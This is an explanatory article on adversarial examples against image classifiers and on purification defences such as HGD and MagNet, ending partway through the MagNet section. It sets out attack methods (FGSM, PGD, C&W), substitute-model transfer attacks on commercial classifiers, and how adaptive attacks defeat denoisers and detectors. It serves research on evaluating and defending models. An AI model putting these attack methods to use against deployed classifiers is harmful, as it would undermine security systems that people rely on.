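# Denoising and generative purification as defences against adversarial examples: HGD, MagNet and Defense-GAN

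## Adversarial examples and what an attacker is assumed to know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists demonstrations against spam filters from 2004. Interest grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed the same weakness in deep neural networks. The image classifier AlexNet labelled a set of photographs correctly, then labelled all of them "ostrich" after changes that a person could hardly see.

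Some defences clean the input before passing it to an unchanged classifier, which researchers call purification. Three early examples are HGD (high-level representation guided denoiser), MagNet and Defense-GAN, from 2017 and 2018. How well they appear to work depends heavily on how the attacker searches for a harmful change to the input and what the attacker knows about the defence.

### What an image classifier computes

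An image enters the classifier as a long list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel of a grey image and three for each pixel of a colour image, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The network turns this list into one score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as probabilities:

$$f(x)_i = \frac{\exp(Z(x)_i)}{\sum_j \exp(Z(x)_j)}$$

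The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the answer is the first class.

A loss function measures how bad the network's answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L(x,y) = -\log f(x)_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 2.17 if the second is. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, using backpropagation to find the direction of each change. An attacker also uses backpropagation, but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image's pixel values to raise the loss.

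Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's answer because their effects add up. For example, a linear classifier might have 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. It multiplies each input by its weight, sums the results, and answers "A" if the total is positive and "B" if it is negative. If an image of class A scores 2, an attacker can lower every input with a positive weight by 0.03 and raise every input with a negative weight by 0.03. Each change lowers the score by only 0.003, but all 1,000 together lower it by 3, from 2 to −1, which changes the answer to B.

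Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the attacker chose each sign by tossing a coin, the score would typically move by about 0.09, some thirty times less than with aimed changes. With $n$ inputs, an average weight of size $m$ and a change of $\varepsilon$ per input, aimed changes shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar gap on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Aimed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

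Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far this explanation applies to them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the attacker's chosen logit changes almost linearly along the path from an image to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this path crosses many of the linear pieces that make up a network, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image. Both findings can hold, since the logit may still change almost linearly overall across many pieces. The adding-up argument is best taken as a reason why inputs with many pixels are vulnerable, not as a full account of deep networks.

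### Norms and budgets

"Slightly changed" needs a measure. Write $\delta$ for the change, so that the altered image is $x' = x + \delta$. Two norms, or measures of size, are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. In the linear example, these are 0.03 and about 0.95. An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.95 could change a single pixel by that full amount, while one with an L∞ limit of 0.03 could change every pixel, but none by more than 0.03.

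The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image $x$. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if it differs from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the classifier assigns it a class other than the true class of $x$. In a targeted attack, the assigned class must be one the attacker chose in advance.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a usual L∞ budget is 8 steps on the 0–255 scale of pixel values, or about 0.031. For MNIST it is often 0.3, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible. No classifier can withstand a budget above 0.5, because the attacker can turn the whole image a uniform grey. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, criticised an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on these grounds. L2 budgets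 are not always comparable, because conventions differ. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, divide theirs by the number of pixels, so their budget of 0.005 is not a plain Euclidean length.

Real attackers have no reason to limit their changes by either norm. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend the tests by arguing that a system that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. A system that withstands the small changes may still fail against realistic ones.

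### Three standard attacks

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

**PGD**, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget, an operation written $\Pi$:

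$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

**The C&W attack**, from Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that puts a target class $t$ ahead of all the others by a margin $\kappa$:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and the attack tries several values of it.

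FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a linear classifier, but only a quick approximation for a deep one. Even so, with a budget of 0.25 it raised a simple MNIST classifier's error rate to 99.9%. PGD is a more demanding test. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of five images per dataset, and the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find examples with much higher loss.

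How robust a defence appears can depend on the attack used to test it. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image they tried. A defence's accuracy against the attacks an evaluator tries may therefore be much higher than its accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

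### Levels of knowledge

Knowledge is the other half of the attacker's strength. The table gives the four levels that matter for a defence which cleans the input.

| Level | What the attacker has | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | The undefended classifier, with no idea that a defence exists | Attack the bare classifier, then submit the result to the defended system |
| Black-box | No parameters of the classifier or the defence | Query the system, or borrow adversarial examples from another model |
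| Grey-box | The defence's design and training data, but not its parameters | Train a copy of the defence and attack the copy |
| White-box | The classifier and the defence, including all parameters | Follow gradients through the whole system |

Papers use different labels for what an attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers, which roughly correspond to oblivious, grey-box and white-box. Meng and Chen (2017), who introduced *MagNet*, use "blackbox" for an attacker who knows all of the classifier's parameters but none of the defence's. An attack by this person on the undefended classifier is oblivious in the table's terms.

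These levels of knowledge can't be strictly ranked, because an oblivious attacker may have exact gradients for the bare classifier but never learn that the defended system behaves differently. A black-box attacker has no gradients but can observe how the defended system responds and adjust. If a defence draws fresh random numbers for each image, a white-box attacker knows how it draws them but not their values.

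Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. They consider success against an oblivious attacker a bare minimum that doesn't show whether the defence can withstand stronger attacks. They ask for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is fixed and using knowledge of it.

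A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. They then measured its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classified correctly under attack, with an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Its robust accuracy was 86.0% against seven-step PGD examples made on an undefended version of the network, and 64.2% against those made on a separately trained copy with the same defence. When they attacked the network itself, it was 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with 20.

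So a paper could report the same network at the same budget as 86% or 46% robust, depending on what the attacker is assumed to know. The norm and budget matter just as much. Athalye and colleagues note that training against L∞ attacks gives only limited protection under other norms, and the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at a budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just above that budget. Robustness figures can be compared only if the attacker's knowledge, the norm and the budget are stated.

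### Transfer

Attackers without access to a model can still attack it because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found this in their first experiments, including between networks trained on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Across their small MNIST models, between 2% and 87% of the examples made on one model fooled another. Even modest rates were well above chance. Examples made on one two-layer network gave a smaller, similar network an error rate of 20.3%, while larger random noise caused no errors.

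An attacker can make adversarial examples built on a substitute model more likely to fool the target by training the substitute to mimic the target's answers. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that training on the attacker's own data relies partly on luck, whereas mimicking brings the substitute closer to the target's actual decision boundary. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained substitutes this way for two commercial classification systems, using only 800 queries to each. Examples built on these substitutes fooled Amazon's system 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Raising the margin $\kappa$ in the C&W attack also tends to make examples transfer better, but it requires a larger change to the image.

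### Adversarial training, the main alternative

A defender can train the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels instead of cleaning the input. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]$, which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss when the attacker picks the worst change $\delta$ within the budget. In practice, PGD generates new changes throughout training. At larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but remained defenceless against PGD. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from a 2018 conference, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031, in line with its original claims, while most of the other defences failed. NIST still counted adversarial training among three resilient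 approaches in 2025. Adversarial training is slow and lowers accuracy on clean images. The same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

### Cleaning the input instead

*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) lists the removal of perturbations by projection as a separate family of defences. Projection moves an input to the nearest point on the data manifold, the thin region of the space of possible images where natural images are thought to lie. For example, an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and almost every way of filling them in looks like static. Images that look like digits are thought to occupy a thin region, within which one can move by slanting a digit or thickening its strokes. Meng and Chen also conjecture that adversarial examples very probably lie off the manifold. If so, projection might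 undo the attack.

The manifold has no known formula, so a defence has to learn an approximation from examples. One tool for this is the autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. Its encoder converts an image into an internal, usually simpler description, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that description. Training minimises the difference between the original and the reconstruction, so the network learns to rebuild images like its training images well and is likely to do worse on others.

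Another is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of a generator, which makes an image from a short vector of random numbers called the latent code, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's images are hard to distinguish from real ones. ("Adversarial" here refers to that contest, not to adversarial examples.) After training, the images the generator can produce serve as a stand-in for the manifold.

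Whatever the tool, the arrangement is the same. A cleaner $g$ sits in front of a classifier $f$, and the system computes

$$f(g(x))$$

For a clean image, $g(x)$ should be close to $x$, so that ordinary accuracy does not drop. For an adversarial image $x'$, $g(x')$ should be an image that $f$ classifies correctly. This approach is practical because the defender can often keep an existing classifier without retraining it, and some cleaners can be trained without adversarial examples. But the second requirement applies to every $x'$ within the budget, including those that an attacker chose using knowledge of $g$. Meng and Chen themselves observed that a defence and its classifier together form a new classifier, which will have its own adversarial examples unless it is perfect.

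## HGD, a denoiser trained on the classifier's own responses

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, an early attempt at purification, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals. It cut the classifiers' error rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, even on adversarial examples made on a different network. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network, they needed only about half the distortion that had fooled the classifier alone. They suggested this may be because the autoencoder had learned to rebuild images without any knowledge of the classification task.

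HGD trains a denoiser to restore the classifier's response to an image instead of the image itself. Liao, Liang and colleagues introduced it in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). They worked with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and defended a pretrained classifier, Inception v3, without changing its parameters. They first trained the denoiser to match the clean image pixel by pixel, and turned to HGD when that failed.

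### The denoising U-Net

The usual tool for this job is a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a clean image from a corrupted one. All the information has to pass through the small layers between its encoder and decoder, where fine detail gets lost. This matters little for MNIST digits, but when Liao and colleagues put such an autoencoder in front of Inception v3, which classifies photographs, accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

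The replacement, a denoising U-Net (DUNET), keeps the encoder and decoder but adds lateral connections between them. The encoder has five blocks of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and each block after the first halves the image's width and height. The decoder has four blocks, each of which enlarges the previous block's output, joins it to the encoder's output at the same resolution, and processes the two together. The lateral connections let fine detail reach the decoder without passing through the lowest-resolution layers.

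DUNET also has a different output. An autoencoder has to redraw the whole picture, whereas DUNET produces only an estimate $\hat\delta$ of the attacker's change, which the system subtracts from the input $x'$:

$$\hat{x} = x' - \hat\delta$$

If the estimate is exact, $\hat{x}$ is the clean image. The network only has to output zeros to leave a clean input unchanged. With DUNET in front of it, Inception v3 classified 75.3% of clean images correctly.

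### Error amplification

Liao and colleagues first trained DUNET as a pixel-guided denoiser, using the loss $\|\hat{x} - x\|_1$, the sum of the absolute differences between the denoised image and the original. They tested it on adversarial examples made with gradients from Inception v3, alone or together with two other networks, computed without the denoiser. The table gives the average error per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier's accuracy. The attack budgets are L∞ limits on the 0–255 scale.

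| Cleaner | Accuracy, clean images | Pixel error, ε = 4 | Accuracy, ε = 4 | Pixel error, ε = 16 | Accuracy, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 58.3% | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| DUNET, pixel-guided | 75.3% | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

At the larger budget, DUNET cut the pixel error by more than 60%, but accuracy was slightly lower than with no defence. The autoencoder doubled the pixel error at the smaller budget, yet accuracy rose from 14.5% to 51.4%. Its error was about 0.036 even on clean images, so nearly all of it came from poor reconstruction rather than the attack. A cleaned image's distance from the original is evidently a poor guide to whether the classifier will label it correctly.

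To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how far a perturbed image $x_p$ drives the classifier from its normal response at each layer. If $f_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ for image $x$, the measure is

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

A value of 0.1 means the layer's output has moved by a tenth of its size. They averaged $E_l$ over 30 images attacked at a budget of 16, then did the same for versions with random noise and versions cleaned by the pixel-guided denoiser. The cleaned images started with a much smaller perturbation than the attacked ones, but the perturbation grew from layer to layer. By the top of the network, its effect was far larger than that of random noise and close to that of the untreated attack. They called this the error amplification effect.

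The linear classifier described earlier helps to explain how a small remaining change can do so much harm. It gave an image a score of 2, and an adversarial change of 0.03 per input lowered the score by 3. A change of 0.06 per input lowers it by 6, to −4. If a denoiser removes 60% of that change, the rest still lowers the score by 2.4, to −0.4, and the classifier still gives the wrong answer. The remaining change is smaller, but every part of it lowers the score. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors are larger but not aimed at the classifier, which may be why they did less damage.

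Later measurements on other networks support the comparison with random noise. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) reports that FGSM perturbations grew faster through a network than random ones of the same size. In the network's third stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end. There, the adversarial perturbations lined up closely with the direction that the final unit stretches most.

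Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found the same growth on CIFAR-10 and explained it with Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A network's constant is at most the product of those of its layers:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{i} \mathrm{Lip}(\phi_i)$$

Twenty layers that can each stretch distances by a factor of 1.2 could together stretch them by a factor of up to 38. Random noise will rarely approach this limit, but an attacker searches for directions that come closer to it. Lin and colleagues also tested the explanation by training a network to keep each layer's constant near 1. Its accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 8 rose from 39.3% to 49.1%, and its accuracy on clean images did not fall. This suggests that amplification contributes to the errors, although FGSM is a weak test.

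This amplification may be uneven across layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared clean images with attacked versions, and with harmlessly transformed ones, across 12 combinations of dataset and network. In 87.5% of the attacked pairs, but only 3.6% of the harmless ones, the change grew between at least two neighbouring layers by more than harmless transformations would normally cause. On average, the largest single jump made up about 70% of the total amplification, by the paper's measure. A loss on pixels does not measure these jumps, while a loss near the network's output reflects all the jumps before it.

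### The HGD loss and its variants

HGD uses the same DUNET but measures its error inside the classifier:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

Each training step starts with a clean image and an attacked copy of it. The denoiser cleans the copy, and the classifier processes both the cleaned copy and the original up to layer $l$. The loss is the difference between the two responses at that layer. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this loss through the classifier to the denoiser, but only the denoiser's parameters are updated. Even a large pixel error in the cleaned copy adds nothing to the loss if the classifier's response at layer $l$ matches its response to the clean image.

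Liao and colleagues tried three versions:

- The feature-guided denoiser compares outputs at the topmost convolutional layer, which hold more information than the final scores.
- The logits-guided denoiser compares the logits, which directly represent the classifier's answer.
- The class-label-guided denoiser replaces the comparison with the classifier's ordinary loss on the cleaned image, and so needs the correct label.

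The feature-guided and logits-guided versions need no labels, because they are trained to match the classifier's response to the clean image. They therefore also learn to restore the classifier's mistakes. If Inception v3 mistakes a clean photograph of a wolf for a husky, the logits-guided denoiser's loss is lowest when the classifier gives the same wrong answer for the denoised image.

All three versions performed similarly. Liao and colleagues made the logits-guided one their default because it balanced accuracy on clean and attacked images well. The class-label-guided one had the lowest clean accuracy, at 74.9%. The logits-guided denoiser reduced $E_l$ at the final layer to nearly the level of random noise, and it raised accuracy from 13.8% to 69.2% on the attacks that had defeated the pixel-guided denoiser at a budget of 16.

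### Learning from examples of attacks

Training HGD requires adversarial examples. Liao and colleagues took 30,000 clean images from ImageNet's training set, 30 per class, and attacked each in seven ways, producing 210,000 adversarial images. Four of the attacks used FGSM: one on Inception v3, one on the related Inception-ResNet v2, one on a ResNet (another common design) and one on all three together. The other three attacks repeated the FGSM step two, four or eight times against the three networks together. The researchers chose the perturbation budget for each image at random from the whole numbers 1 to 16.

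HGD took less computation to train than ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples made using several other models. HGD needed fewer than 30 passes over 210,000 images, while ensemble adversarial training needed about 200 passes over 1.2 million. Liao and colleagues concluded that learning to denoise is much easier than learning to classify and resist attack at the same time.

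The drawback is that HGD depends on the attacks chosen for its training, whereas MagNet and Defense-GAN learn from normal images. All seven attacks follow the sign of the gradient within an L∞ limit of at most 16, so the training does not prepare the denoiser for attacks that shift or bend parts of the image or change a few pixels a great deal. In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that defences built on known types of attack tend to overfit them and to cope poorly with very different types. Liao and colleagues themselves wrote that HGD's denoising ability depends on how representative its training set is, and named finding a better set of attacks as future work.

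A denoiser doesn't necessarily need to be trained on attacks. Gu and Rigazio also trained an autoencoder to remove random noise from MNIST digits, and it reduced error rates on adversarial examples to between 4.9% and 11.5%. Autoencoders trained on attacks against the same classifier did better, at 2.2% to 2.7%, but the difference was small compared with the original error rate of nearly 100%. MNIST is much easier than ImageNet, so we can infer little from this about how well HGD would have worked if trained only on random noise.

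### Adding noise instead of removing it

The name "denoiser" is somewhat misleading, because HGD's output contains more pixel noise than the adversarial image it receives. Liao and colleagues plotted each denoiser's estimate $\hat\delta$ of the attacker's change against the actual change $\delta$, pixel by pixel, and fitted a line $\hat\delta = k\delta$. A perfect denoiser would give $k = 1$ with no scatter. The pixel-guided denoiser had $k$ below 1, so it removed only part of the attack. The logits-guided denoiser had $k$ above 1, so it overcorrected, and its points were widely scattered around the line.

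Liao et al. inferred that HGD works in two ways. It subtracts the attacker's change, as shown by the strong correlation between HGD's estimate $\hat\delta$ and the actual change $\delta$. It also adds a perturbation of its own that pushes the classifier towards the right answer. On this reading, HGD is an "anti-adversarial transformer", which turns a hard image into an easy one without necessarily restoring the original.

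Subtracting too little was a large part of the pixel-guided denoiser's problem. Liao and colleagues tested this in their supplementary material by doubling the denoiser's estimate, which brought $k$ close to 1. At a budget of 16, accuracy rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, about two-thirds of the way to the logits-guided denoiser's 69.2%. At a budget of 4, it rose from 20.0% to 40.7%, still far below 75.2%. Doubling the estimate also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 points. The logits-guided denoiser must therefore also have learned something from its loss that scaling could not supply.

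These findings distinguish HGD from projection onto the data manifold. A projection should move an attacked image closer to natural images, but HGD moves it further from its clean original. Its success depends on how a particular classifier labels the result, so the favourable perturbation may work only for the classifier that guided HGD's training.

### Transfer to another classifier and to unseen classes

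Liao and colleagues took the denoiser trained with Inception v3 as its guide and placed it in front of a ResNet. Against test attacks made with Inception v3's gradients at a perturbation budget of 16, the ResNet's accuracy was 38.4% undefended, 71.7% with this denoiser and 72.9% with one trained using the ResNet as its guide. On clean images, the first denoiser lowered accuracy by about one point and the second by almost nothing. So most of what HGD learned was useful to both classifiers, and one denoiser could in principle protect several. However, the training set already included attacks made on a ResNet, so the test conditions were not entirely new.

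They also tested whether the denoiser worked on classes of object missing from its training data. They trained a new denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. At a perturbation budget of 16, it raised accuracy on attacks against Inception v3 from 15.3% to 65.7%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The denoiser had evidently learned something about the attacks that did not depend on the objects pictured. Inception v3 had already learned all 1,000 classes, so the experiment doesn't show that HGD would help a classifier with unfamiliar objects.

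Both experiments show that HGD transfers across classifiers and classes. They don't test whether it transfers across types of attack, because they used the same kinds of attack as the training set.

### What HGD assumes about the attacker

Liao and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker used the gradients of the classifier under attack, and black-box if the attacker used only other models, regardless of whether the attacker knew about the denoiser. They acknowledge in a footnote that their white-box attacks are what *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* calls oblivious attacks, which take no account of the defence. Their black-box examples, generated with Inception v4, took no account of the denoiser either. HGD's results therefore rest on the assumption that the attacker does not know about the denoiser, or at least does not adapt to it.

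*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still credits HGD with greater robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks, without the qualification that belongs with the "white-box" label.

Liao and colleagues emphasised black-box attacks, arguing that white-box attacks are less likely against real systems. The competition that HGD won in 2017 was based on a similar assumption. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the attacking teams had to submit programs that would fool an unknown classifier. Kurakin and colleagues add that denoising can be effective under those conditions, but that defences of this kind had failed against attackers who knew about them.

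Athalye and Carlini (2018) rejected the assumption in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They argued that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present, and that even a black-box attacker may know the defence exists without having its parameters.

HGD offers little protection once the attacker has those parameters. Its denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network with no randomness. Training already sends gradients back through the classifier and into the denoiser, so an attacker only has to continue the same calculation to the input pixels. Standard PGD, run this way, reduced accuracy to 0%.

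The weakness comes partly from the training examples. Liao and colleagues made all of them before training began, using classifiers without a denoiser, so none of them targeted the combined system. They suggested generating attacks during training as a next step. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried this on CIFAR-10 by retraining HGD on examples made against the denoiser and classifier together. This improved robust accuracy but did not eliminate the weakness.

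Zhou and colleagues also found that HGD can weaken a classifier that is already robust. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 43.3% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8. With the original form of HGD in front of it, and an attacker who knew both parts, accuracy fell to 7.9%. Against oblivious attacks, HGD had improved robust classifiers. In Liao and colleagues' supplementary tests on ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained Inception v3 from 61.7% to 72.5% at a budget of 16. Zhou and colleagues then designed a new denoiser, with a loss that also penalises attacks on the denoiser itself. With this denoiser, the CIFAR-10 network had 41.7% accuracy, slightly below the 43.3% it achieved without one.

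## MagNet, autoencoders that reject or repair an input

Unlike HGD, MagNet learns from clean images alone and can refuse an input. Meng and Chen based it on two reasons why a classifier might mislabel an adversarial example. Some examples lie far from the data manifold, but the classifier has to label them anyway, as when a digit classifier receives an image with no digit in it. Others lie close to the manifold, but where the classifier generalises poorly. The name compares the manifold to a magnet, which pulls in nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones.

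Every input takes the same route:

1. One or more detectors each compute a score for the input. If any score exceeds its detector's threshold, MagNet rejects the input and gives no label.
2. If the input passes, the reformer, which is an autoencoder, replaces it with a reconstruction.
3. The unchanged classifier labels the reconstruction.

Meng and Chen count MagNet as correct on an adversarial example if it either rejects the example or labels it correctly. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error. MagNet's reported accuracy under attack therefore differs from the robust accuracy used so far, and it can be higher than the accuracy on clean images. An attacker who only wants the system to stop working would count a rejection as a success.

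### Detecting large reconstruction errors

The first type of detector uses an autoencoder, $ae$, trained to reproduce clean images. Its score is the reconstruction error:

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

With $p = 1$, $E(x)$ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the input and its reconstruction. With $p = 2$, it is the Euclidean length of the difference, which gives more weight to large errors in a few pixels. Meng and Chen used one detector of each type on MNIST and only $p = 1$ on CIFAR-10. Since an autoencoder tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, $E(x)$ should indicate how far $x$ is from the manifold.

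They set the threshold without using any attacks. They first chose an acceptable false-positive rate, the share of clean images that the detector wrongly rejects. They then chose the lowest threshold that stayed within this rate on 5,000 clean images kept out of training. The rate was 0.1% for each MNIST detector, or five images, and 0.5% for the CIFAR-10 detector, or 25 images. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors.mag_net* (2019) implements this by sorting the errors of the clean images and taking the one at the chosen rank. This procedure controls the number of false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the detector will catch.

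A made-up image with four pixels shows the calculation. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 with $p = 1$.

| Input | Pixel values | Reconstruction | E(x), p = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.10, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.88, 0.11, 0.81, 0.18 | 0.06 | Accept |
| Each pixel changed by 0.03 | 0.87, 0.13, 0.77, 0.23 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.79, 0.20 | 0.07 | Accept |
| Each pixel changed by 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.86, 0.13, 0.78, 0.21 | 0.30 | Reject |

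MagNet's detector catches large perturbations but misses small ones, because they add very little to the reconstruction error that the autoencoder already makes on a clean image.

Reconstruction error can also be low for images that are nothing like the training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025) give a simple case in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. If all the training points lie on a straight line, an autoencoder can learn to copy points on that line, and it may then copy distant points on the same line equally well. They found a similar failure with an autoencoder that was trained on real images of the digits 4, 5 and 7 and compressed each image to two numbers. They searched for an image that it rebuilt well and found one that did not look like any of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47.

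This result does not carry over directly to MagNet. The failures appeared with only some random starting points, and they were worse in networks of ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, than in networks of sigmoid units, whose output levels off. MagNet's main detectors use sigmoid units. However, its CIFAR-10 autoencoder has a different weakness. Its hidden layers hold as many numbers as the image itself, so nothing in its shape prevents it from learning to copy any input. Meng and Chen added a little random noise to its training images, which gave it something to remove.

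More recent measurements suggest that the detector's success depends heavily on the attack. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) used MagNet as a baseline for telling clean CIFAR-10 images from altered ones. MagNet's accuracy ranged from 44% to 81%, and for seven of the 13 types of alteration it was below the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of the alterations, such as blurring and rotation, are quite different from the small changes MagNet was designed for.

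### Comparing the classifier's answers

The second type of detector looks for small changes with a large effect on the classifier. It runs the classifier twice, on the input and on its reconstruction, and compares the two sets of probabilities, $P = f(x)$ and $Q = f(ae(x))$. For a clean image they should be similar. Meng and Chen observed that for an adversarial example they can differ a great deal even if the reconstruction error is small. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

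$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as they move apart.

This measure can miss large changes in the logits. Softmax turns a large lead in the logits into a probability very close to 1, and a still larger lead gives almost the same probability. If one class has a large lead both before and after reconstruction, the divergence is close to zero, even if the lead has shrunk a lot. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits $Z(x)$ by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax.

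Suppose the classifier in this example has two classes. The image with the change of 0.03 per pixel gives the wrong class a lead of 20 in the logits, and reconstruction reduces that lead to 8. The table compares this image with a clean image that the classifier classifies with less confidence, and with a much stronger attack.

| Input | Lead before and after reconstruction | JSD, T = 1 | JSD, T = 10 | JSD, T = 40 |
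|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 6 and 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.00002 |
| Small attack | 20 and 8 | 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Strong attack | 100 and 60 | almost 0 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |

Without a temperature, the clean image has the highest score of the three, so any threshold that accepts it also accepts both attacks. At $T = 10$, the small attack scores about 100 times as high as the clean image. The strong attack is easier to distinguish from the clean image at $T = 40$, because dividing its logits by 10 still leaves the wrong class with nearly all the probability.

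Meng and Chen also found that low temperatures worked better on attacks that gave the wrong class a small lead, and high temperatures on those that gave it a large one. On CIFAR-10 they used two of these detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40, and allowed each a false-positive rate of 1%. On MNIST they found the reconstruction-error detectors were enough.

### The reformer

An input that passes the detectors may still be adversarial, so the reformer is meant to move it towards the manifold while leaving clean images almost unchanged. Meng and Chen considered adding random noise, which might disturb the attacker's pattern, but rejected it because noise doesn't depend on what normal images look like. It changes clean and adversarial images alike, in random directions.

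For example, the attack on the linear classifier at the beginning changed each input by 0.03 and lowered the score from 2 to −1. To move the score by a typical amount of 1, random noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.32 per input, more than ten times the attacker's change, and it would still move the score in the wrong direction half the time.

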